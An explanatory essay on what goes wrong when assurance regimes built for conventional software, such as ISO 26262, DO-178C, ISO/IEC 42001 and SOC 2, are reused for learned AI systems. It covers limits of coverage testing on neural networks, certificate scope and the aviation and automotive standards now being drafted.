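# What goes wrong when assurance regimes designed for one technology are reused for AI

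## What an assurance regime does and what it assumes about its object

An assurance regime is an organised way of giving outsiders grounds to trust something they cannot check themselves. It consists of criteria, evidence, assessors and published statements. For example, airlines rely on one regime for aircraft software, and investors rely on another for company accounts. In the past few years, companies and regulators have applied several of these regimes, or close copies of them, to artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these AI products are learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from instructions a person wrote. The older regimes were developed for other objects, and the value of their results depends partly on what those objects were like.

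On 1 September 2026 CMiC (2026), a Toronto company that sells business software to the construction industry, announced that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The certifier, Schellman, had examined CMiC's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which the company governs its AI work. The certification covers one product, a chatbot named AL that answers questions about a customer's data. In the same release, CMiC describes AL as a "certified AI chatbot" and lists it alongside AI agents that match purchase orders, reconcile accounts and assign cost codes. The announced scope does not mention those agents. Eight days later CMiC (2026) announced new agents, whose tasks include setting up jobs.

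The buyer knows from the certificate that an outside firm looked at how CMiC runs its AI work and found that it met the standard. The buyer does not learn how often AL gives a wrong figure or what the purchase-order agents do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal treatment of AI agents, makes the same distinction. It treats certification of a management system as evidence about how a company governs its systems, and says that an assessor who wants to know how a particular system behaves needs a different engagement. Certifiers have rules against confusing the two. European Accreditation's *Clients reference to certification body* (2024) quotes the clause that binds them, which says "There shall be no ambiguity" about what the certificate covers or who granted it. The British certifier BSI, in *Management System Standard Certification*, forbids clients to put its management-system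 mark on products. CMiC's opening sentence gives the scope correctly, so a careful reader would not misunderstand it, though a hurried one might.

### The parts of a regime

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements that an assurance engagement needs: three separate parties, a subject that can be assessed, suitable criteria for judging it, enough evidence of the right kind, and a written report. The three parties are the assessor, the party responsible for the subject, and the users who will rely on the report. If the subject changes over time, the assurance also needs a period of validity.

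A certificate that LL-C (2026) issued to Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen, is short enough to take apart completely.

| Part | What it is | On Auditdata's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The thing to which the requirements apply | The company's AI management system, for its use of AI in software work, consulting and internal processes |
| Criteria | The requirements | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, with version 02 of the company's Statement of Applicability |
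| Evidence | What the assessor examined | A date only: last on-site audit on 2 April 2026 |
| Assessor | Who examines and decides | LL-C |
| Statement | What the assessor signs | The management system complies with the standard; the certificate "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services" |
| Period of validity | How long the result holds | 9 April 2026 to 8 April 2029, with a first surveillance audit by 9 April 2027 |

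The evidence row is nearly empty. A reader learns when the auditors visited but not what they examined. The criteria also need scrutiny, because a Statement of Applicability is the company's own account of which of the standard's controls (measures for reducing a risk, such as an access rule or a review) it applies. Under ICAEW's *The five elements*, criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, but a buyer who has not seen the Statement of Applicability cannot judge whether these are.

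The object of assurance can be almost anything. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's official vocabulary, allows a product, a process, a set of data, a claim, a person or an organisation. It also classifies assessors by their interest in the result. The provider's own checks are first-party, a customer's are second-party, and checks are third-party only if the body doing them is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. Checks by a consultant working under the provider's control are still first-party.

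### Tests, audits and certificates

ISO/IEC defines a test as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it. An audit gathers information about an object and judges how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand.

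Certification is an independent body's written assurance that an object meets specified requirements. ISO publishes many of the standards but doesn't issue certificates. In the official vocabulary, attestation means issuing any statement that an object meets specified requirements, which is why Gaia-X's glossary entry *Certification* can define certification as third-party attestation. Accountants and most people who buy software use the word more narrowly, for a signed opinion on claims that the examined organisation has made about itself.

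In accreditation, an oversight body assesses the assessors to confirm that they work "competently, impartially, and consistently", in the words of the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). For example, Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited Schellman. That accreditation covers Schellman's competence and bears on Anthropic only through Schellman's work.

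People outside the standards bodies use "audit" and "assurance" more loosely. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" only for an examination of outcomes, which is mostly done after deployment and is somewhat punitive, and "assurance" for work that continues throughout a system's life and covers process as well as outcomes. ISO/IEC would also call an examination of a process an audit, so a statement that a vendor's AI has been "audited" leaves unclear what the auditor examined.

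### Written software and learned systems

To make a program reject invoices above a limit, a programmer writes a line of code. An assessor can find that line, check which requirement it implements, and test it with invoices above and below the limit. In a learned system, nobody writes the line. Developers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs on those examples are close to the desired ones. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes the result as a mapping *f*: *X* → *Y* from possible inputs to possible outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, has billions of weights, and an assessor cannot expect to find one that holds the invoice rule.

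The training examples also replace much of the specification. They show what the developers wanted for certain inputs and leave the rest to the training procedure. This makes testing harder, because testers need an oracle, a source of correct answers to compare the output with. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, observes that traditional testing assumes a well-defined oracle and deterministic behaviour, and that machine learning violates both assumptions.

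Zhou's point about determinism needs a qualification. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* notes that a trained model that has stopped learning is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same response. A chatbot's answers vary largely because of what surrounds the model. The software usually draws each next word at random from probabilities the model computes, earlier turns of the conversation change the input, and the vendor may retrain the model or replace it.

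The harder difference is in how developers treat error. Engineers treat a bug in written software as something to find and remove. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, classes software failures as systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause and only a design change can eliminate it. Developers of a learned system expect some outputs to be wrong and report performance as a rate. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) borrows the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's phrase "probably approximately correct" for such results and concludes that any assurance about them must also be probabilistic.

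Suppose an assessor asks a chatbot 1,000 independent questions and it answers every one correctly. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. At the customary 95% confidence level, the test can therefore rule out error rates above roughly 0.3%, but not lower ones. If the buyer's customers ask 10,000 questions a day, an error rate of 0.3% means 30 wrong answers a day. Even this bound holds only if customers ask the same sort of questions as the assessor did.

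The contrast between AI and conventional technology can be exaggerated. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, points out that hardware and software have misbehaved in baffling ways before. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, always required strong assumptions, and a proof about one component doesn't establish how it will interact with others. The same paper attributes a widespread abandonment of requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system is for, to the belief that machine learning is wholly novel. Shaw likewise holds that specifications of conventional software never captured everything people cared about. AI and conventional software seem to differ in degree in how fully they can be specified. They differ more in how well people can read them, because source code, however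 bad, is text that one person wrote and another can follow.

### Three regimes and their targets

Standards for safety-critical software, such as DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars, govern how developers build and check a program. They call for developers to write down requirements, link each piece of code to the requirement it serves (traceability), and measure how much of the code the tests exercise (structural coverage). These steps are meant to catch design mistakes, such as a requirement that nobody implemented, code that no requirement calls for, or two parts of a program that write to the same memory at once.

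Buyers of AI are most likely to see organisational certificates and attestations. For its commercial products, Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 27001 (an information-security standard) and SOC 2 (a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls). These regimes are meant to expose companies whose safeguards exist only on paper or have nobody in charge of them. They are evidence about a product only if good processes produce good systems. Kim and colleagues assume this for their own method and say they have not tried to establish the causal link, which would take long-running studies across several sectors. The assumption is plausible, but a buyer cannot tell from it how much better the product will be.

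A smart-contract audit examines a program that runs on a blockchain and moves digital assets. Strangers can often call the program directly, and its developers may be unable to change it after launch, so one exploitable mistake can cost users all the assets it holds. Auditors read a fixed version of the code, usually before launch, and publish a list of the flaws they found, graded by severity. Unlike management-system certifiers, they examine the product itself, but only as of one date.

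### Five assumptions to test

An assurance regime assumes that someone can write down the required behaviour. ISO/IEC define a specified requirement as a need or expectation "that is stated", so the assessment does not cover needs that nobody states. According to Shaw, many needs stay unstated because experts do not notice what they know, clients omit what seems obvious to them, and designers do not write down their reasons. For a chatbot that can be asked anything, the unstated part is very large. Some requirements can still be stated precisely, for example that the chatbot must never show one customer's figures to another. It is unclear how much of what buyers care about can be stated this precisely.

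The regimes also assume that the assessor can inspect whatever produces the behaviour. Inspection requires access, and assurance providers have told the UK government that they struggle to get information about the systems they assess. The companies involved cite commercial confidentiality or security concerns. A contract could secure access, but it is unclear what an assessor would then learn from looking at the weights.

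An assurance regime also assumes that the version examined is the version in use. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In Shaw's paraphrase of the company's first analysis, it had validated its code in February and released only data that night. Much of what determines a learned system's behaviour is also data in this sense. Zhou notes that a new model version from the supplier, an edited prompt template or new documents for the system to draw on can alter a language-model feature while the host program's code stays the same. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditdata's certificate runs for three years, which may be reasonable for a management system, since policies tend to change more slowly than models.

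An assurance regime's scope may not cover the place where harm arises. The certification that Amazon's cloud business announced in November 2024 covered four named AI services, according to Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. A customer who builds on one of them adds prompts, data and permissions, and harm may come from the combination. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite as a warning the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which killed 346 people. They count integration failures among the primary causes: the manufacturer had updated control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. Aviation already had dedicated integration audits, so this kind of gap is not unique to AI, though it may be wider in AI. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that 57.3%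 of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system.

Last, assurance requires an assessor who is able and willing to report faults. Ability depends partly on skills. In September 2025 the UK government found that certifications of competence in AI assurance existed, but that their quality was hard to ascertain and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of them. On willingness, ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another party's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier can be independent of a client and still favour it in the hope of winning next year's contract. In frontier AI, the client's influence may extend beyond payment. Brundage and colleagues report that when an assessment draws on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its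 timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes.

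## Safety standards for written software applied to trained networks

Standards for safety-critical software depend heavily on two of these assumptions: that someone can write down the required behaviour, and that an assessor can inspect whatever produces it. Committees wrote the aircraft standard DO-178C and the car standard ISO 26262 for programs that people specify and can read. A neural network gives an assessor little to read, because it passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic whose results depend on weights set in training. Researchers have gone through both standards to find out which steps still work on a network, and committees are writing new documents to cover the steps that don't.

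### How the standards produce confidence

Under ISO 26262, the developer first identifies hazards, such as a car braking hard on an empty motorway. The developer then rates the risk of each hazard, sets a safety goal to counter it and derives requirements from the goal. The ratings, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, run from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Each requirement inherits the rating of its goal, and a higher rating means more work. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), the 2011 edition highly recommends that software rated C degrade gracefully after an error. For software rated D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

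The developer then refines each requirement in steps. Take a requirement that a car must brake if it would otherwise hit the vehicle ahead within 1.5 seconds. An engineer turns this into a formula, and a programmer turns the formula into code, where `s` is the closing speed in metres per second and `d` is the distance in metres:

```
if s > 0 and d < 1.5 * s:
    brake()
```

At each step, reviewers compare the new text with the one it came from, and testers later check the code against the requirements. Engineers draw this process as a V, with increasingly detailed specifications down the left side and increasingly large tests up the right. Traceability links connect each requirement to its code in both directions.

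DO-178C has a similar structure. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that the standard measures test coverage in two steps. Developers first check that every requirement has a test, then run those tests and record which parts of the code they exercise. Code that no test reaches may be an unintended function, or a sign that a requirement or a test is missing. If a programmer had left in a line that turns braking off whenever the distance sensor reads zero, as a convenience in the workshop, the tests written from the requirement would probably never reach it, and the coverage report would show that the line had not run.

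How much of this applies depends on the worst effect that a failure of the software could have.

| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives for low-level requirements | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Yes | Every statement, every decision, and every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous | Yes | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | Yes | Every statement |
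| D | Minor | No | None |
| E | No safety effect | No | None |

Low-level requirements are the ones detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly, like the braking formula.

None of these steps measures how often the software fails. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the principle behind ISO 26262 as an inference from rigour: if the developers work carefully enough for the level of risk, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable. The strength of that inference depends on the quality of the steps. A coverage measurement adds confidence because it could have exposed a mistake, so a perfect score adds very little confidence on software where it cannot expose one.

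### Full coverage from one input

A very small neural network can do the same braking job. Its code has three lines, and the car brakes when `y` is above zero:

```
a = max(0, w1*s + w2*d)
b = max(0, w3*s + w4*d)
y = w5*a + w6*b
```

Suppose training has set the six weights, `w1` to `w6`, to 2, −1, −1, 1, 1 and −1. A tester enters a closing speed of 10 and a distance of 5. Then `a` is 15, `b` is 0 and `y` is 15, so the car brakes, which is right for a collision half a second away. This one test runs every line, so statement coverage is 100%. If the programmer wrote `max` as a function with an "if" inside, the test also takes both of its branches, one when computing `a` and the other when computing `b`.

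If `w1` and `w2` are both changed to 1, the same test again gives 15, the car brakes, and coverage is still 100%. But with the original weights, `y` is above zero exactly when `d` is less than 1.5 times `s`, as required. (Between `d` = `s` and `d` = 2`s`, for example, `y` equals 3`s` − 2`d`.) With the new weights, `y` is above zero whenever the gap is closing, so the car brakes for a lorry 100 metres ahead that it is approaching at walking pace.

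Large networks give the same result. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier study of deep networks in which "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case is enough for full coverage.

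A test with a distant lorry would catch the altered network, so testing against requirements still works. But the developers no longer get a warning if they forget to write that test. An unwanted function in the ordinary program usually takes up lines of its own, whereas the network's wanted and unwanted behaviour run through the same three lines and differ only in the numbers.

Coverage doesn't check the numbers in ordinary programs either. If the requirement called for 1.5 and the programmer typed 15, coverage would still be 100%. But a reviewer could catch that error by comparing the code with the requirement, whereas no single weight in the network represents the 1.5. With only six weights, some algebra recovers the rule. For a model of realistic size, Dmitriev and colleagues assume that nobody can map individual weights to functions, and they conclude that DO-178C's traceability objectives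 are unachievable.

Dmitriev and colleagues also consider whether a network's weights could count as a parameter data item, DO-178C's term for a file of settings that changes what software does without changing its code. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. That is practical for a short configuration table, but they think it is impossible for a large network.

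### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay and colleagues found that machine learning affects five areas of ISO 26262, some more seriously than others. It creates new kinds of fault, such as a bad training set, but these still lead to a familiar failure, a wrong output for some input, so they think the standard's failure analysis can stay as it is. The standard's definition of a hazard is too narrow, however, because it covers only harm from malfunctions. A driver who overestimates the automation and stops watching the road can crash even though nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

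The V model assumes that developers can specify a component completely, but a training set specifies it only through examples, which are always incomplete. For some tasks, a complete specification may not exist. "Identify pedestrians" is a clear enough high-level requirement, but nobody can write the rules that separate every pedestrian from everything else, which is the main reason to use machine learning for the task.

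Their fourth area is how much of the system is learned. Some developers have trained a single end-to-end network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. ISO 26262 relies on dividing software into components that people can understand and check separately, but retraining an end-to-end network can change any such division inside it. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage this design.

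The last area is the standard's list of 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual components. Salay and colleagues sorted these 34 by whether a developer could use them on a learned component. Testing at boundary values works unchanged because the tester doesn't need to see inside the component. Fault injection also works unchanged, with engineers deliberately introducing faults by cutting connections or altering weights at random. A walkthrough, in which colleagues read through the code together, would need adapting. A rule against using one variable name for several things has no counterpart in a network. About 40% of the techniques, or roughly 14 of the 34, were inapplicable. Most of the highly recommended techniques that did carry over belonged to the lower risk levels.

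The 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki is more informative about what is lost, because it covers more methods, 83 in all, and weights each by how strongly the standard recommends it. If developers have a specification but cannot interpret the implementation, methods carrying 97% of the weight in testing still apply, but only 26% in verification, which includes reviews and inspections. If they can interpret the implementation but have no specification, about half the weight remains in both groups. Developers of a pedestrian detector usually face both problems, so presumably even less of the weight remains. Because the methods were not weighted by the faults they catch, these figures measure how much of the standard a developer could still follow, not how many faults would be missed.

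Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard state requirements by intent and by the maturity of the technique. The rule about variable names exists to help people notice bugs, so the standard could require any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer. This approach works well where an accepted substitute exists. Structural coverage has a clear intent, which is to find behaviour that nobody asked for, but in 2022 Dmitriev and colleagues still described many of the new methods for networks as in their infancy. Until a method matures, an assessor working from intent has to decide case by case whether the developer's substitute is good enough.

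### Certifying a network at Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a developer could get a network certified under the existing aviation standards at Level D, where a failure has only minor effects.

One approach moves training out of software development. Systems engineers write the requirements in ordinary text, train a network to meet them and hand the finished network to the software team. The team treats the network as a detailed design and turns it into code, much as aviation teams already do with design models under a supplement called DO-331. In DO-178C's terms, the network replaces the low-level requirements, which have objectives only at Level C and above. At Level D, the team mainly has to show that the program meets its high-level requirements, handles abnormal inputs and runs properly on the target computer, and that its tests cover the high-level requirements. The team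 can show all of this for a network with conventional tests.

The argument holds only for a network that was trained on examples with known answers and stops learning before it goes into service. The operating system, drivers and other conventional software around it must meet DO-178C as usual.

The argument fails at Level C because the team would have to check that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, and that the tests cover them. Reviewers cannot do this by reading weights. Running the network on test data would satisfy some of the objectives, as simulation does for design models, but not those for traceability or coverage.

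The reasoning seems sound, but the result is due more to DO-178C's light requirements at Level D than to any progress in understanding networks. At that level, assessors also evaluate ordinary software largely without examining its internals, so a network is not much harder to assess.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since accepted a network at this level. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a function, built by Cofer's employer Collins Aerospace, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A compact network replaces a calculation that needed much more computing power, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence would meet the existing rules. They had chosen an easy case so they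 could work out what evidence to ask for with little risk to flights.

### New documents for aviation and cars

EUROCAE and SAE International, which write standards for the aviation industry, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document, which will be numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, has taken longer than planned. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked cases are due in mid-2027.

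The first issue of the standard will cover only networks trained on labelled examples and then frozen, up to Level C. That is one level higher than Dmitriev and colleagues could go. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on Levels A and B.

They also report a disagreement over what kind of evidence should count. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data covers the valid inputs, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA has a good point. DO-178C could rely on process because reviewers also read what the process produced, and they mostly can't do that with a network. However, showing that a finished model has a very low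 error rate takes a very large number of tests.

European regulators have started from general rules. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, said in guidance published in March 2024 that it would initially refuse learned components at Levels A and B. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. An EASA (2026) paper for a September conference of aviation authorities still describes the specifications as a proposal. In June 2026 EASA (2026) also published a new draft of its guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to operations with no human present. Some pilots want a stricter approach that, taken literally, would rule out most neural networks. Halldale's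 *Navigating the Runway* quotes ECA, a pilots' association, objecting to "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track.

Carmakers can already work from published documents such as ISO 21448, which deals with unsafe behaviour in a car where nothing has malfunctioned. The cause might be a sensor or algorithm that is not good enough for the conditions, or a driver who misuses the system in a foreseeable way. The standard therefore covers the inattentive driver whom ISO 26262's definition of a hazard left out. Salay and Czarnecki, who described it while it was still in development, wrote that it applies at the vehicle level and sets no requirements for building the software.

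ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses the learned component itself. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less formal agreement than a full international standard. The risks it covers include "output insufficiencies", or outputs that are not good enough for safety. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes it as an extension of ISO 26262's V model that adds checks on data quality and coverage, and monitoring of the AI while the car is in use.

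*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under some conditions and hand control back to the driver on request. A developer may know how many crashes per million kilometres are tolerable and still not know how often the camera network can be allowed to miss a cyclist.

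### Data requirements and a defined operating domain

The new documents call for a link from each requirement to data rather than to a line of code. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 stresses a two-way link between every AI safety requirement and the matching dataset requirements. A requirement to detect pedestrians at night would lead to a requirement for enough correctly labelled night-time images. EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, goes further and says developers should document every stage from raw data through preparation and training to the final model, so that an auditor can see how they produced each version.

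If a car's trained network misses pedestrians in the rain, engineers can check whether the training data included enough rain, but they cannot find and correct only the weights responsible. They have to retrain the network. Salay and colleagues point out that even training twice on the same data can produce different models, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can usually argue that most of the rest still works as before.

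In place of structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, developers assess how much of the system's operating domain the tests have sampled. The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, which for an aircraft function might include altitudes, weather and types of runway. Developers collect data across this domain and test the model on a part they held back from training. EASA also wants evidence of how well the results carry over to new inputs, and of how the model responds to noise and small disturbances.

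This works very well for the braking network. Speeds up to 40 metres per second and distances up to 200 metres, in whole units, give 8,000 combinations, and a computer can try them all in an instant. The altered weights would fail at once. It works much less well for a camera, because even a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels can take 2^1024 forms, a number with 309 digits. Developers therefore describe the domain in terms a person would use, such as rain, dusk or a child partly hidden by a parked car, and sample each. Ten such conditions with five grades each already make almost ten million combinations, and a network may still fail on a feature nobody listed.

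Defining the domain is also hard in practice. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on defining the system's domain, deriving the narrower domain of the learned component, and keeping the two traceable to each other. It is not clear what the domain would be for a chatbot that people may ask anything, so a developer who wanted to apply this approach would first have to restrict the chatbot to a narrow job.

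The aviation draft adds a check for errors introduced between training and use. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much smaller ones in the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues draw the process as a W, with one V for building and checking the trained model and another for implementing it and integrating it into the aircraft. Between the two, the developers must show that the converted model performs like the one they trained. DO-178C and its hardware counterpart still apply to the code and hardware that run the converted model.

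### Keeping the old standards around a confined network

Most of an AI-based system in a car or an aircraft is still ordinary software, so there is a good case for keeping the old standards and making the learned part small. EASA's guidance groups the network with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, applies the new objectives to that group, and leaves everything else to existing rules. Some of the old objectives also apply to the network unchanged. Dmitriev and colleagues find that a developer can meet DO-178C's requirements for planning, version control and quality assurance for a learned system at any level of criticality.

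Ordinary code can also limit what the network can do. A guard around the braking network might allow braking only when `d` is less than 4 times `s`. With the altered weights, the network would still command braking for the distant lorry, but the guard would block it. Developers can trace the guard to a requirement, review it and measure its coverage as they would for other code. Salay and colleagues recommend a broader version, a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours from which the learned component may choose. They consider such measures necessary at high risk levels because they doubt that better training data alone will ever bring the error rate low enough.

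Some functions suit this approach well. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a network that estimates how much charge a battery holds, in a system with no complex sensors. The study first separates the parts that stay under ISO 26262 from those that fall under ISO/PAS 8800. The Collins altitude function is similar, with the further advantage that the calculation it replaces can presumably supply the correct answers for testing.

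Engineers could also have written these functions without a trained network. The braking guard works because distance and closing speed are numbers a rule can use, but developers who can write the whole rule hardly need the network. Where they do need one, as in recognising pedestrians, a guard can check much less. Salay and colleagues give the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This rule removes some false detections, but it cannot find a pedestrian the network has missed. They also suggest running several recognisers trained on different data and treating disagreement as a warning, which helps unless all the recognisers miss the same person.

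Aviation regulators have so far given little credit for confining a network. In other systems, engineers can sometimes assign a component a lower assurance level because another part would catch its failures. EASA's 2024 guidance does not allow this for items inside the learned part, and the FAA gave Collins's network no relief for being one component of a larger system. EASA also said it would initially refuse networks at Levels A and B, so even a guard written to the highest standard would not have made a network acceptable at those levels.

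## Certificates for the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

Collins Aerospace gave the FAA test results for its altitude network, but a company that buys a chatbot or a hiring tool usually gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report about the vendor. Under both regimes, the assessor examines the people and procedures around a network, so nobody needs to read its weights. This makes both regimes easy to apply to AI but limits what a buyer can learn from the result.

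### From scope to certificate

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants and wants a certificate first sets the scope of its AI management system, which might cover the whole company or only the team behind one product. Under the standard, the company must consider its circumstances and what customers, regulators and others expect of it, but it decides the scope itself.

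Next, the company assesses its risks. It decides how much risk it will accept, lists what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and how serious each item is. One item might be that the software ranks older applicants too low because it learned from past hiring decisions. The standard also requires an AI system impact assessment of how the system could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse.

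The company then chooses controls for the risks it wants to reduce and compares its choice with Annex A, a list of 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. The controls cover topics such as responsibilities, data quality, testing, event logs and information for users. The company may add its own controls, and it may leave out listed ones if it can justify the omission. It records these decisions in the Statement of Applicability.

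To address the risk of age bias, the company would probably rely on the controls for data quality and for verification and validation. The verification and validation control requires the company to define and document how it will test the system, with criteria for doing so. It does not specify which test to run, how many applicants to include or how large a difference between age groups is too large.

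Before the certifier arrives, the company must carry out an internal audit, and its senior managers must review the results. In stage 1 of the certification audit, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether staff do what the documents describe. For example, they might pick three of the year's twelve software releases and ask for each release's bias test and the name of the person who approved the release. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for the certifiers.

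If one of the three releases has no test record, the auditors report a nonconformity. They would probably class it as minor if it looks like an isolated lapse. If nobody had tested any release, the nonconformity would be major, because the management system could hardly achieve its purpose. The company has to correct a major nonconformity before it can get a certificate, but for a minor one the certifier normally accepts a plan to correct it. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision. The certificate then lasts three years, subject to surveillance audits.

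Suppose all three records exist, and one shows that the software ranked older applicants slightly lower. The auditors would check whether the company compared this result with its own criterion and acted on it, but they would not normally repeat the test. If the criterion was lenient but the company had documented its reasons, the release could pass.

Most of this procedure comes from older standards. ISO 9001, a quality-management standard first published in 1987, established that a certifier could judge a company by how it plans, carries out, checks and corrects its work, whatever the company makes. ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, contributed the risk assessment, the annex of controls and the Statement of Applicability. A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can save a lot of work by extending its existing document control, internal audits and management reviews to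 AI.

The older standards cover work whose results are generally easier to check or predict than those of AI management. A buyer can measure the bolts made by a factory with an ISO 9001 certificate. Information security is harder for a buyer to check, but many of its controls have dependable effects. For example, closing a former employee's account stops that person from logging in with it. Testing a hiring model for bias is less dependable, because a company can follow its test procedure exactly and still miss the bias.

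### How a SOC 2 report works

SOC 2 comes from accounting. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes its criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The vendor's management writes a description of its system and a statement, called an assertion, that its controls meet the chosen criteria. An independent accounting firm examines both and signs an opinion, which can include reservations. This is not a certification, though vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

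In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly between three and twelve months. Suppose a vendor promises to close each person's account within one day of their leaving. For Type I, the accountant checks that a suitable procedure exists. For Type II, the accountant might pick 25 people who left during the period and check when the vendor closed each account. The Type II report lists the tests and any exceptions, so a buyer learns considerably more from it than from a one-page ISO certificate.

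Even a sample with no missed deadlines gives only moderate confidence. By the same calculation as for the 1,000 chatbot questions, finding none among 25 leavers rules out miss rates above roughly 11%, but not lower ones. Accountants also use other evidence, such as watching the procedure and inspecting settings, so their overall confidence may be higher.

For an AI vendor, the accountant could sample releases in the same way and confirm that someone ran the evaluation and approved the result. A clean sample would be evidence of how often staff follow the procedure, but not of how often the model is wrong, because the accountant would not have checked the model's answers.

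The SOC 2 category closest to model quality is processing integrity, which calls for a system's processing to be complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. An accountant can test this for a payroll program by recalculating some of the payments. Testing a chatbot that summarises contracts is much harder, because two good summaries of the same contract can differ and a fluent one can omit an important clause. A vendor can also leave this category out of the report, so a buyer should check which categories the report covers before drawing conclusions from it.

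### What the existing certificates cover

Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 vary a good deal in scope, even when they come from the same certifier.

| Company | Certifier | Announced or issued | Scope as described publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Schellman | November 2024 | Four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Anthropic | Schellman | January 2025 | The company's AI management system |
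| Microsoft | Mastermind | July 2025 | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| Auditdata | LL-C | April 2026 | AI in software work, consulting and internal processes |
| CMiC | Schellman | September 2026 | One chatbot, AL |

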